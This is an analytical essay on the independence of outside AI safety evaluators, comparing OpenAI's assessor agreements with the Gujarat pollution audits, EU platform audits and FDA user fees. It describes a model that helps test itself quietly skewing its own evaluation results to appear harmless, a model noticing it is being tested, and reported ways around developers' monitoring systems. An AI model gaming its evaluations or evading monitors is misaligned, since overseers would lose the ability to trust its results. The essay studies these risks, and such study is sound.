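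On 16 November OpenAI announced its first agreements, with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo and Transluce are research organisations that study how AI models behave, and Goodfire is the company that had declined to be bought. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had accepted independent assessments of its safety controls.

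The four organisations got very different terms.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI chooses which employees may talk | The public, in two reports, after redactions |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase | The public, after redactions |
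| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff | The public, except for results on internal-only models; a board committee gets everything |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Few published details | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some results made public |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo researchers would work inside OpenAI for four months, the longest such stay with a published length. They can read relevant code and training records and question unfinished versions of a model. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, risks security or exposes intellectual property. OpenAI agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks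 bad.

That promise will be hard to enforce. Almost everything inside an AI company is somebody's intellectual property, and Apollo cannot judge whether OpenAI had a second reason for withholding a document that Apollo has never seen. Apollo can count refusals, though. Few people would suspect a cover-up if OpenAI turned down two requests in fifty, but they would have good reason to if it turned down twenty and most of those concerned the same training run.

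The rules about employees differ most from ordinary employment. OpenAI chooses the people Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report from Boise State Public Radio. If an engineer outside the approved group knew that a monitor had failed for two weeks in the spring, they could tell Apollo only by accepting that OpenAI would know about the conversation. After the October dismissals, many engineers would probably keep quiet.

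Apollo cannot report even an approved employee's remark until it establishes the fact from other evidence or gets OpenAI to confirm it formally. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but also gives the company a say over the evidence it is least able to select in advance.

METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed work was narrower. In October, Mother Jones reported, METR had called for access that would ideally be comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Within the selected run, however, METR sets its own priorities and can examine monitoring records and query intermediate versions of the model. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope.

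Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will see at least one internal-only model and the models' raw reasoning, but may publish results only on released models. This restriction is serious because a company may use its most capable models internally for months before the public hears of them. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. It can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report.

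Unlike the others, Goodfire is closer to a supplier than an auditor, because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings and will use them to improve training. The work may well make models safer, but it would be a mistake to count Goodfire as a fourth independent opinion.

### Was it an overpromise?

OpenAI's critics mostly accept that the projects are worthwhile but object that they fall short of the pledge. thezvi calls the partners credible but points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

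Two of the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October say the company is retreating. Tomek Korbak called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise". Mikita Balesni recalls that during his last week he watched auditors negotiate over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they were having these conversations after such a public commitment. Both are in a dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support them on this point. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

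OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for the most important safety claims.

This defence has some merit. An outsider with an employee's full access could read trade secrets, customers' data and employees' private messages, most of which have no bearing on safety. METR's August investigation also started small and grew. OpenAI would be more convincing if it had said in November which parts of September's pledge it was postponing, and until when.

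The disagreement became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was interpreting the whole scope of the assessment as part of the training of a single model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI initially planned to give. He said assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. Neither side has named a request that OpenAI refused.

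If Meinke's description is right, Apollo's access is too limited for its task. Apollo is supposed to assess four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert control and that no model attempted it during internal use. Records of one training run could disprove the first claim if they showed that OpenAI's system rewarded such behaviour. But they could not show that the claim holds for other runs, and they would provide almost no evidence about internal use, which happens outside that run and may involve other models. Nightingale argued in a memo that the access was insufficient and that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

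Such a report would be honest and would embarrass OpenAI. The assessors' strongest protection is the right to explain publicly what they were not allowed to see. It seems to have worked in August, when OpenAI produced more transcripts after a draft described how incomplete the first ones were. But it works best on a company that cares about its reputation, and readers see the explanation only after the work is over.

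Anthropic's pledge deserves the same scrutiny. Anthropic made its promise first, but the November terms show that the phrase "employee-like access" specifies little by itself. The pledge's value depends on whom Anthropic's evaluators may talk to, which records they may search and who can remove a sentence from their reports.

### Models that help to test themselves

A company can give an auditor everything it has and still pass on distorted results, because the model being audited may have helped produce them.

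Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. In the system card, which describes the model's tests and results, Anthropic disclosed that it had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software for the model's own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. It acknowledged that a misaligned model could in this way influence the infrastructure meant to measure it, but did not believe this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6.

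A model could distort a result unintentionally. Suppose engineers test a model 1,000 times on a dangerous task, and 50 attempts crash because the test computer runs out of memory. The engineers ask the model to fix the problem, and it makes the reasonable-sounding suggestion to discard the crashed attempts. That leaves 950 attempts, of which 30 succeeded, a rate of 3.2%. But long attempts are the most likely to run out of memory, and they may also be the ones in which the model was making progress. If 25 of the 50 crashed attempts would have succeeded, the real rate is 5.5%.

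A tired engineer could make the same suggestion, but an engineer's mistakes have no particular connection to the model's abilities. A model with the goal of appearing harmless would have an opportunity here to pursue it. A developer could reduce the risk by having people, or a model from a different developer, review every change to the test software. This would use up some of the time saved, and Anthropic was short of time.

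According to the Opus 4.6 system card, the outside tester Apollo Research received an early version of the model on 24 January, less than two weeks before release. Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. If a model behaves well when it thinks it is being tested, that is weak evidence of how it behaves otherwise. Apollo judged that it would need substantial further experiments, which would take significant time, and stopped there. *Scheming research*, Apollo's list of its assessments, records that it declined to give a formal assessment of the model. The same list includes an assessment of GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released on the same day as Opus 4.6.

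Apollo was right not to issue a verdict it couldn't support. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it refused to approve a proposal it had no means of checking. In their model, nothing goes ahead when neither side knows enough, but Opus 4.6 was released anyway because Apollo had no power to delay it and Anthropic was relying on its own tests. Refusing therefore protects an auditor's reputation and warns careful readers, but it protects the public only if a product cannot be released without the auditor's approval.

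### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

Auditors of large internet platforms have a much stronger position under European law than METR, which had to wait for an invitation. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. They must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises, answer their questions and not hamper their work.

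The law lets a platform remove confidential information from the published audit report, but the platform must send the complete version to the European Commission and a national regulator and explain what it removed. Transluce's unredacted findings, by contrast, will go to a committee of OpenAI's own parent organisation. The law also requires auditors to explain in their report why they could not examine something or reach a conclusion.

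The auditors work mostly from records that the platform designed and keeps. The platform first gives them a description of its internal controls and the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. They can test whether the controls work as described, and they can reject a benchmark, but they start from the platform's account of what there is to check.

For example, the Act requires platforms to make it easy for users to report illegal content. Suppose a platform received 10,000 reports in a year and, according to its log, dealt with 9,500 of them on time. The auditors check a sample of cases from the log and confirm the 95% rate. If another 5,000 people started a report but gave up because the form was confusing, the log doesn't include them. The auditors' figure is correct for the logged reports, but it leaves out a third of the people who tried to use the system.

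Something like this may have happened on Facebook and Instagram. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that both platforms put unnecessary steps in the way of people trying to report illegal content, and used confusing designs that could discourage them. Meta denied breaking the law. A log of completed reports would do little to settle the dispute, because it would leave out the people who were put off reporting.

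The Commission can check a platform without relying on the audits, by demanding internal data and explanations of its algorithms and by inspecting its offices. Approved researchers can also request internal data to study risks such as harm to children, under a procedure that took effect in October 2025. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, these powers raise *E*, the chance that somebody other than the company finds out. Auditors can raise *E* much more simply by opening ordinary accounts, reporting a few hundred illegal posts in different languages, and counting how many of the reports appear in the platform's log.

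## When the audited company chooses and pays the auditor

The Digital Services Act gives auditors wide access to a platform, but the platform hires and pays them. Most companies hire and pay their accountants in the same way. An auditor with all the access it needs can still have a reason to report less than it finds, because a client who dislikes the report can hire somebody else next year.

### What it costs to keep an auditor honest

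In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) studies how supervisors come to side with the people they supervise. He describes an agent who does the work, a supervisor who learns how well the agent did it, and a principal who relies on the supervisor's report. In one example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and a production engineer inspects a sample and reports how many faults it contains.

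If the principal can see every payment among the three, it can get honest reports by paying the engineer a fixed wage whatever the report says, because the engineer then gains nothing by lying. This stops working when the worker can secretly reward the engineer. Reported faults reduce the worker's pay, so both can gain if the engineer reports fewer faults and they share the extra money. In Tirole's most extreme case, the principal sees only that the parts arrived. The engineer then always understates the faults, so the principal gains nothing by hiring one.

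Tirole expected most of these hidden rewards to take some form other than money. He also argued that long relationships make it easier for the two sides to keep their bargain, which helps explain why organisations bring in outside consultants and rotate civil servants between posts.

A simplified version of Tirole's argument gives the reward needed to keep an auditor honest. Suppose an auditor's report of a problem would cost the company *S*, and a fraction *k* of that amount can reach the auditor as future business if the auditor hides the problem. The principal offers the auditor a reward *s* for reporting the problem. The auditor tells the truth if *s* is at least *kS*. If *S* is 100 and *k* is 0.4, the principal has to pay 40.

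The principal can also pay someone to repeat the measurement. If this back-check happens with probability *q* and a false report brings a penalty *F*, the condition becomes *s* + *qF* ≥ *kS*. With a 20% chance of a back-check and a penalty of 100, an auditor who lies expects to lose 20, so the necessary reward falls from 40 to 20.

These sums assume that the auditor cares only about money, is indifferent to risk and trusts the company to return the favour. They also assume that a back-check always exposes a lie and that the principal can collect the full penalty. A small audit firm that could pay only 50 before going bankrupt would expect to lose 10, so the reward would have to be 30.

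The principal could instead reduce *k*. If someone other than the company chose next year's auditor, *k* might fall to 0.1. The auditor would then gain only 10 by lying, and the back-checks would deter that without any reward. But even a small *k* leaves a large incentive to lie when *S* is very large. If a bad report would delay an AI model at a cost of $50 million, a *k* of 0.01 would still let the auditor gain $500,000 by lying, which is a lot of money to a small evaluator.

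An auditor who earns 40 for each report of faults has a reason to invent them, or to threaten a clean company with such a report. Rewarding accuracy is safer, but the principal then needs a second measurement to compare with the auditor's.

### Bias without a bargain

The auditor in this model knows the truth and decides whether to hide it, but real auditors may not recognize the truth in the first place. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman gave people information about a company and asked them to estimate its value. Some played a buyer or a seller, and others played an auditor working for one side. The auditors' estimates favored their clients. This bias persisted in private estimates, even though the researchers rewarded accuracy, so the participants seem to have believed their own figures.

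Nobody had offered these people a bribe, and they had known their "client" for only a few minutes. Professional auditors have training and a reputation to protect, but they may also spend years with a client that provides much of their income.

If the bias is sincere, penalties will work less well than the formula suggests. An auditor who believes a report is accurate doesn't expect a back-check to contradict it, so has no reason to change it beforehand. Back-checks could still help by repeatedly showing the auditor that the errors all favor the client.

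### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best test of what happens when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays the auditor is a two-year experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Starting in 1996, Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor measured air and water pollution on three visits and sent the results to the factory and the regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and no audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row. A firm that filed false reports could lose its licence.

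Hardly anyone trusted the reports, though. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would typically have cost around 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new kind of audit in 2009 and 2010, while the rest kept hiring their own auditors. They randomly assigned an auditor to each selected factory and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew that their readings might be checked, but not at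 which factories.

In the second year the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers back-checked some of the other factories without warning their auditors, to see how truthful ordinary audits were. For soot and dust, the auditors had reported 93% of these factories within the legal limit, including 73% just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The researchers found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

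The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the true readings did not. Both would have clustered there if factories had cleaned up exactly as much as the law demanded, or if industry had persuaded the government to set the limit where most factories already were. The back-checks also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported, apparently because writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring. Some auditors had therefore made their own clients look dirtier than they were, which is hard to explain as bias in the client's favour.

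| | Factory hires auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust: audit readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust: back-check readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: extra readings within the limit in audits, compared with back-checks | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants. Some false reports continued, as the remaining cluster of soot and dust readings shows.

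Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new system, so the experiment had not simply attracted more honest auditors. This also suggests that much of the false reporting was deliberate, because auditors who were sincerely mistaken about how to measure pollution would presumably have made the same mistakes under both systems.

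The research team also measured pollution at factories in both groups about six months after the last audits, and on average it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution at the dirtiest factories. The fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far above the limits, so those factories had the most to lose from an honest report. Capping the top 1% of readings makes the average fall about half as large, though Duflo and colleagues have good reasons to think those extreme readings were genuine.

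The researchers introduced the reforms together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. Reported pollution under the new system jumped relative to the other factories when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, though something else might have changed then too. Auditors whose work at an ordinary factory had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at ordinary factories, which suggests that checking has an effect of its own. Higher fees alone are unlikely to explain much, because the average fee rose by 21,000 rupees, while doing the work properly cost about 26,000 more.

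The parts of the reform probably depended on each other. If factories had still chosen their auditors, a firm with a lenient reputation would have kept winning clients even with occasional back-checks. If nobody had repeated the measurements, an auditor could have collected the higher fee without taking any, or accepted a side payment from the factory. In the formula, random assignment lowered *k*, back-checks raised *q*, and higher pay gave auditors more to lose.

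### Why more customers may not help

Having many clients does less to keep an auditor independent if all of them want a lenient result. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel, examined about 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State. Garages there test cars on the state's behalf, but drivers choose the garage and pay for the test. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed.

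No single driver matters much to a garage, but nearly every driver wants a pass, and other people breathe most of the exhaust. When the state limits what garages can charge, they have few ways to compete other than leniency. The study was not an experiment, and neighbourhoods with many garages may differ in other ways, but customers did leave after failed tests, which supports the explanation that competition makes garages lenient.

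Credit rating agencies have a similar problem with far larger clients. A company or bank that issues a bond usually pays an agency to rate it, and investors rely on the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study by John Griffin and Dragon Tang, who examined one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans and other debts. The agency's surveillance team made more accurate judgements than the team closer to the business, and the difference predicted later downgrades.

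In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the rating agencies to agree to charge issuers upfront. An issuer could no longer refuse to pay after seeing a disappointing rating, but it could still take its next bond to another agency.

### What AI companies give their evaluators

OpenAI offers to pay all of its outside assessors, in cash or with free or discounted access to its models, and some decline. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), no payment depends on an assessment's results. The promise is useful, but like Cuomo's agreement, it doesn't cover future business. OpenAI could pay an assessor in full for a harsh report and then hire a more lenient one for the next model.

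Outsiders would also struggle to see how much was at stake, because the sample contract terms that OpenAI published with the promise treat the terms of the agreement as confidential. The sample terms also call the assessor a "supplier" and require written approval before publication.

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It relies on donations, and it refuses those from employees of frontier AI companies or made at their direction. It seems to have tightened that rule. In an undated post in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, apparently from before the change, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR would take money from some employees, though not from senior decision-makers, and would keep it below half of its funding. METR can now afford to refuse these donations, having raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

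METR does accept free computing credits, as it did for its investigation at OpenAI. Credits are worth money, but an evaluator cannot pay salaries with them. An evaluator already depends on the company for access to an unreleased model, so credits for testing that model add little to its dependence. Credits for general research are closer to a gift. Barnes writes that several companies provide these even when METR is not evaluating anything for them. If a company took offence and withdrew its credits, METR would have to replace them with donors' money. An annual list of what each company gave, and for what purpose, would help outsiders judge how much this matters.

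METR still has reasons to keep companies happy, even though it refuses their cash. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that the need for good working relationships influenced the project's design, including the decision to offer participating companies a "silent exit option". In the formula, *kS* stands for anything valuable that a company can give or withhold, which for METR is mostly access.

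The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage founded after seven years at OpenAI, has a slightly different funding policy. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, it refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. When AVERI launched in January, Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reported that it had raised $7.5 million and that its donors included AI company employees below executive level, whose donations METR would now refuse.

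AVERI refused payment for testing Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in the summer of 2026. The test was a trial of a method that kept the questions hidden from Google. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and the partners published the method but no safety score. This was reasonable because the aim was to show that the method worked, but the public learned nothing about the model, even though the evaluator was unpaid.

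FAR.AI, another research non-profit, takes the opposite view of fees. In *We are committed to transparency*, it says it charges companies "to avoid subsidizing private actors" and gives non-profits and public bodies a discount. This is a fair objection to free evaluations, because a foundation that pays to test a commercial product covers a cost the product's maker could easily afford and has less money left for research that no company would buy.

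### Apollo's second line of business

In January 2026 Apollo Research left its non-profit sponsor and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and that a non-profit would struggle to meet it (Apollo Research, 2026). The company raised money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y and set up a team to build tools that monitor AI coding agents.

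Apollo planned to keep evaluating the leading developers' models and to offer its monitoring products first to companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents. Its best customers may therefore be the companies it evaluates. Suppose a developer paid $500,000 a year for evaluations and $3 million for monitoring software. If it disliked an evaluation, it could cancel the larger contract and say it had found a better product.

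Accounting firms once had a similar conflict when they sold consulting to the companies they audited. The United States restricted such services in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Apollo's announcement sets no comparable limit, though it keeps the product team separate from the research.

Apollo also reserves one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the company's mission ahead of other considerations. Apollo will add a second mission director when the board grows to six. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a prominent critic of the AI companies. The other directors could outvote him, but if he resigned in protest, people would ask why.

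Apollo does not seem to have acted to protect future sales since the change. Weeks after the announcement it declined to give a formal verdict on Claude Opus 4.6, and in December its head of research publicly criticised OpenAI over the terms of its assessment. Sales to many ordinary businesses could also make Apollo less dependent on a handful of developers and donors. This dependence would be easier to judge if Apollo disclosed what share of its revenue came from each company it evaluated.

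### Donors whose wealth comes from AI

An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies may still depend on people who have invested in them. In November 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, called on AI companies to use evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, replied that many of the group's own members are not. He traces money from rich investors in AI companies through charities to evaluators, and describes staff moving among all three. He asks how people would feel about the same arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell.

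Bak-Coleman takes his standard from METR's conflict-of-interest policy. The test is whether a reasonable person outside METR who read the full details of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes one such case. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led an early investment round in Anthropic and is also the main funder of SaferAI. SaferAI's researchers produced the safety-policy scores in which Anthropic came first, and an Anthropic researcher has advised SaferAI on its method. However, SaferAI has lowered its rating of Anthropic three times, and even Anthropic's winning score was low. Anyone who suspects favouritism can rescore the policies, because the policies and the criteria are public, whereas few readers can repeat a test of an unreleased model.

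The largest donor in the field is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In October 2026 it gave $22.7 million to Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, according to Epoch AI's *Our funding*. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job at Anthropic has influenced any grant.

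An organisation that relies on a few donors can be vulnerable even if those donors never interfere. The same article reports that Redwood Research's revenue fell from about $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The fall may only reflect the timing of large multi-year grants, but an organisation living on its savings has good reason to consider what its next donor would want it to study.

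Some critics argue more broadly that evaluators and AI companies want the same kind of oversight. Companies can cite outside tests as proof of responsibility, and evaluators gain standing and work from their access. Both do better if companies may keep building while evaluators look for danger than if governments forbid new models until someone proves them safe. On this view, a company can benefit even from an evaluator that reports every finding truthfully.

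Evaluators answer that someone has to learn how to test these systems before any law can require testing. METR says that independent funding lets it choose the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate. Its donors include large foundations such as Pew and Packard, as well as groups closer to the AI safety movement. Barnes says the overlap in staff arises because judging a company's safety argument increasingly depends on details of how it trained the model. People who understand those details could usually work for an AI company, so METR has to compete for them. Barnes concedes that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

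The evaluators can also point to unflattering findings they have published. In 2026 METR reported ways to get around the internal monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Bak-Coleman documents the connections but does not identify a finding that they changed, and he says his point concerns the structure and how the public will see it. That is not enough to meet the causal test for merger capture. It also seems unlikely that a donor would press an evaluator to soften one report to protect a shareholding. Donors more plausibly influence which evaluators exist and what they study. A foundation that expects AI development to continue might pay for better tests and decline to fund research into whether a company should train a model at all. Every report it paid for could be accurate, and it would still have influenced the field by leaving other research unfunded.

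### Audits that the law will require

Donations can pay for a few careful investigations a year, but soon every large developer will need an audit. In July 2026, Illinois passed a law whose audit requirement takes effect in 2028. According to MINT Research, it requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The developers will hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did.

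A company's choice of evaluator can matter even if the company pays nothing. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named METR as a suitable organisation to evaluate AI companies independently. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) describes the argument that followed about METR's ties to the industry, with David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, among the critics. METR charges no fee, but a developer's recommendation can still bring it access, influence and perhaps donors. An evaluator that hopes to be recommended again could lose these benefits by displeasing the developer.

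Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding for audits, or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". Under that rule, a developer would pay a set fee to an auditor that someone else assigned. The developer could not reward leniency with another contract, so *k* would fall even though companies still paid for the audits. The Gujarat experiment is encouraging but does not test this rule directly, because the researchers took both the choice of auditor and the payment away from the factories.

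Back-checks would be harder to copy in AI audits. In Gujarat, a second team could visit the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment. An AI developer may have changed the model by then, along with its instructions and safeguards. To repeat a fifth of an auditor's tests, a second auditor would need the developer to keep the exact version the first one tested and let another group of outsiders use it.

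## When the regulator is funded by the industry it regulates

Many government regulators also get part of their funding from the companies they regulate, usually through user fees that cover the cost of the regulator's work. A factory in Gujarat could replace an auditor it disliked, but a drug company that wants to sell in the United States cannot choose another regulator. A regulator can therefore get most of its income from an industry without depending on any one company's goodwill. Whether this is safe depends on the terms of the fee.

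### The terms that matter

Suppose ten companies each pay $10 million a year towards a safety regulator that costs $100 million. If the law compels them to pay and the legislature sets the amount, no company can punish the regulator by withholding its share. If payment is voluntary, or if companies can move to a different regulator, each can threaten to withdraw a tenth of the budget. If the fee expires every few years and the legislature renews it on terms the industry has accepted, the companies can threaten the regulator's funding together but not individually.

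Fees often come with performance targets, which tend to measure speed because companies lose money while they wait for a decision. A regulator knows the next day that it has missed a deadline, but may take years to learn that it approved something dangerous.

It also matters whether the regulator keeps the fees it collects. If the fees go to the treasury and the legislature sets the regulator's budget separately, losing a company doesn't directly reduce that budget. A regulator funded by its own fees has to worry about revenue much as a business does.

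### Drug fees in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs in the United States. By the early 1990s its reviews took well over two years on average, and drug companies and patients wanted them to be faster. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Companies would pay fees that the FDA would use to hire reviewers, and in exchange the FDA would commit to review deadlines.

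*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes the FDA's drug review system as a clock that starts when a company submits its application. The FDA aims to review nine out of ten applications by the deadline, which is six months for priority drugs, such as those for illnesses with no satisfactory treatment, and ten months for most others (12 until 1997).

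Industry fees covered 7% of the FDA's drug review costs in the 1993 financial year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* shows that they covered 77% of about $1.76 billion in 2025. Congress tried to stop fees from replacing public money by requiring the FDA to spend at least as much from its ordinary budget as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation. The FDA spent $399 million from that budget in 2025, when the minimum was $288 million, but the fees had grown much faster than the minimum.

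The design of the fee gives the FDA little reason to favour any particular drug. A company pays when it applies, about $4.3 million in 2025 for a drug with new clinical data, and gets no refund if the FDA rejects the drug. Around 80% of the money is meant to come from an annual charge on products already approved. A formula in the law sets the total the FDA aims to collect, so approving more products lowers the charge on each one without raising the total. If 2,800 products share a target of $1.2 billion, the charge is about $429,000 per product each year. If the FDA approves another 100, it falls to about $414,000.

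The fees put pressure on the FDA because its power to collect them lapses every five years unless Congress renews it. At the end of the 2025 financial year, the agency had reserves for about eleven and a half weeks. Carpenter and colleagues point out that if the FDA missed its deadlines, it risked embarrassment and the loss of tens of millions of dollars for staff. Congress could have set no expiry date. The FDA's fees for non-medical products, such as tobacco, generally have none, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget*.

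### Renegotiating every five years

Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate the agency's performance goals and put them in a written agreement. Patient groups, academics and the public can comment, but the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has generally accepted the negotiated terms unchanged.

The two sides needed 127 negotiating sessions for the renewal due in 2027, according to Orelli (2026), in *BIO 2026*. Consumer groups got far less time. At the FDA's sixth consultation with outside stakeholders, in April 2026, the stakeholders raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and independent researchers' access to data, according to a meeting summary (FDA, 2026). By then the FDA was presenting an overview of a proposed agreement.

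The industry can also win concessions on matters that have little to do with review times. The Trump administration wanted companies to pay a $10 million penalty if they first tested a drug in people overseas. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reported that by April negotiators had replaced the penalty with a $2 million fee cut for companies that ran these first trials in the United States. The dispute was about industrial policy and isn't evidence of laxer safety standards, but it shows that the regulator was bargaining with companies over what they would pay.

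The FDA published the proposed agreement on 14 August 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) reports that it includes a discretionary one-time extension of a review deadline, which could give reviewers more time in a difficult case. The public comment period ended in October. The agreement must reach Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). The current fees expire on 30 September 2027.

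The agreements and the laws behind them have also determined how the FDA may spend the money. At first it could spend fees only on reviewing drug applications, so the industry was paying for faster approvals but not for finding out which approvals had been mistakes. Later renewals let the agency also use fees to watch for harm after a drug goes on sale.

### What the fees bought

The average drug review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) puts the median today at 12 months for standard applications and eight for priority ones. It also reports that about 70% of new medicines are now approved first in the United States, whereas in 1992 about 70% were first approved elsewhere.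 The Chamber, a business lobby, gives the fee system too much credit by attributing the whole change to it, but sick people did get drugs sooner.

The extra staff probably explain much of the increase in approval speed. The FDA's drug centre had 1,041 employees in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005. In a 2003 *Health Affairs* study, Daniel Carpenter and three colleagues found that approvals sped up as staff numbers rose, and that it mattered little whether fees or taxes paid the salaries. Taxes could presumably have paid for the same speed without giving the industry a place in the negotiations, though Congress had shown little sign of offering the money.

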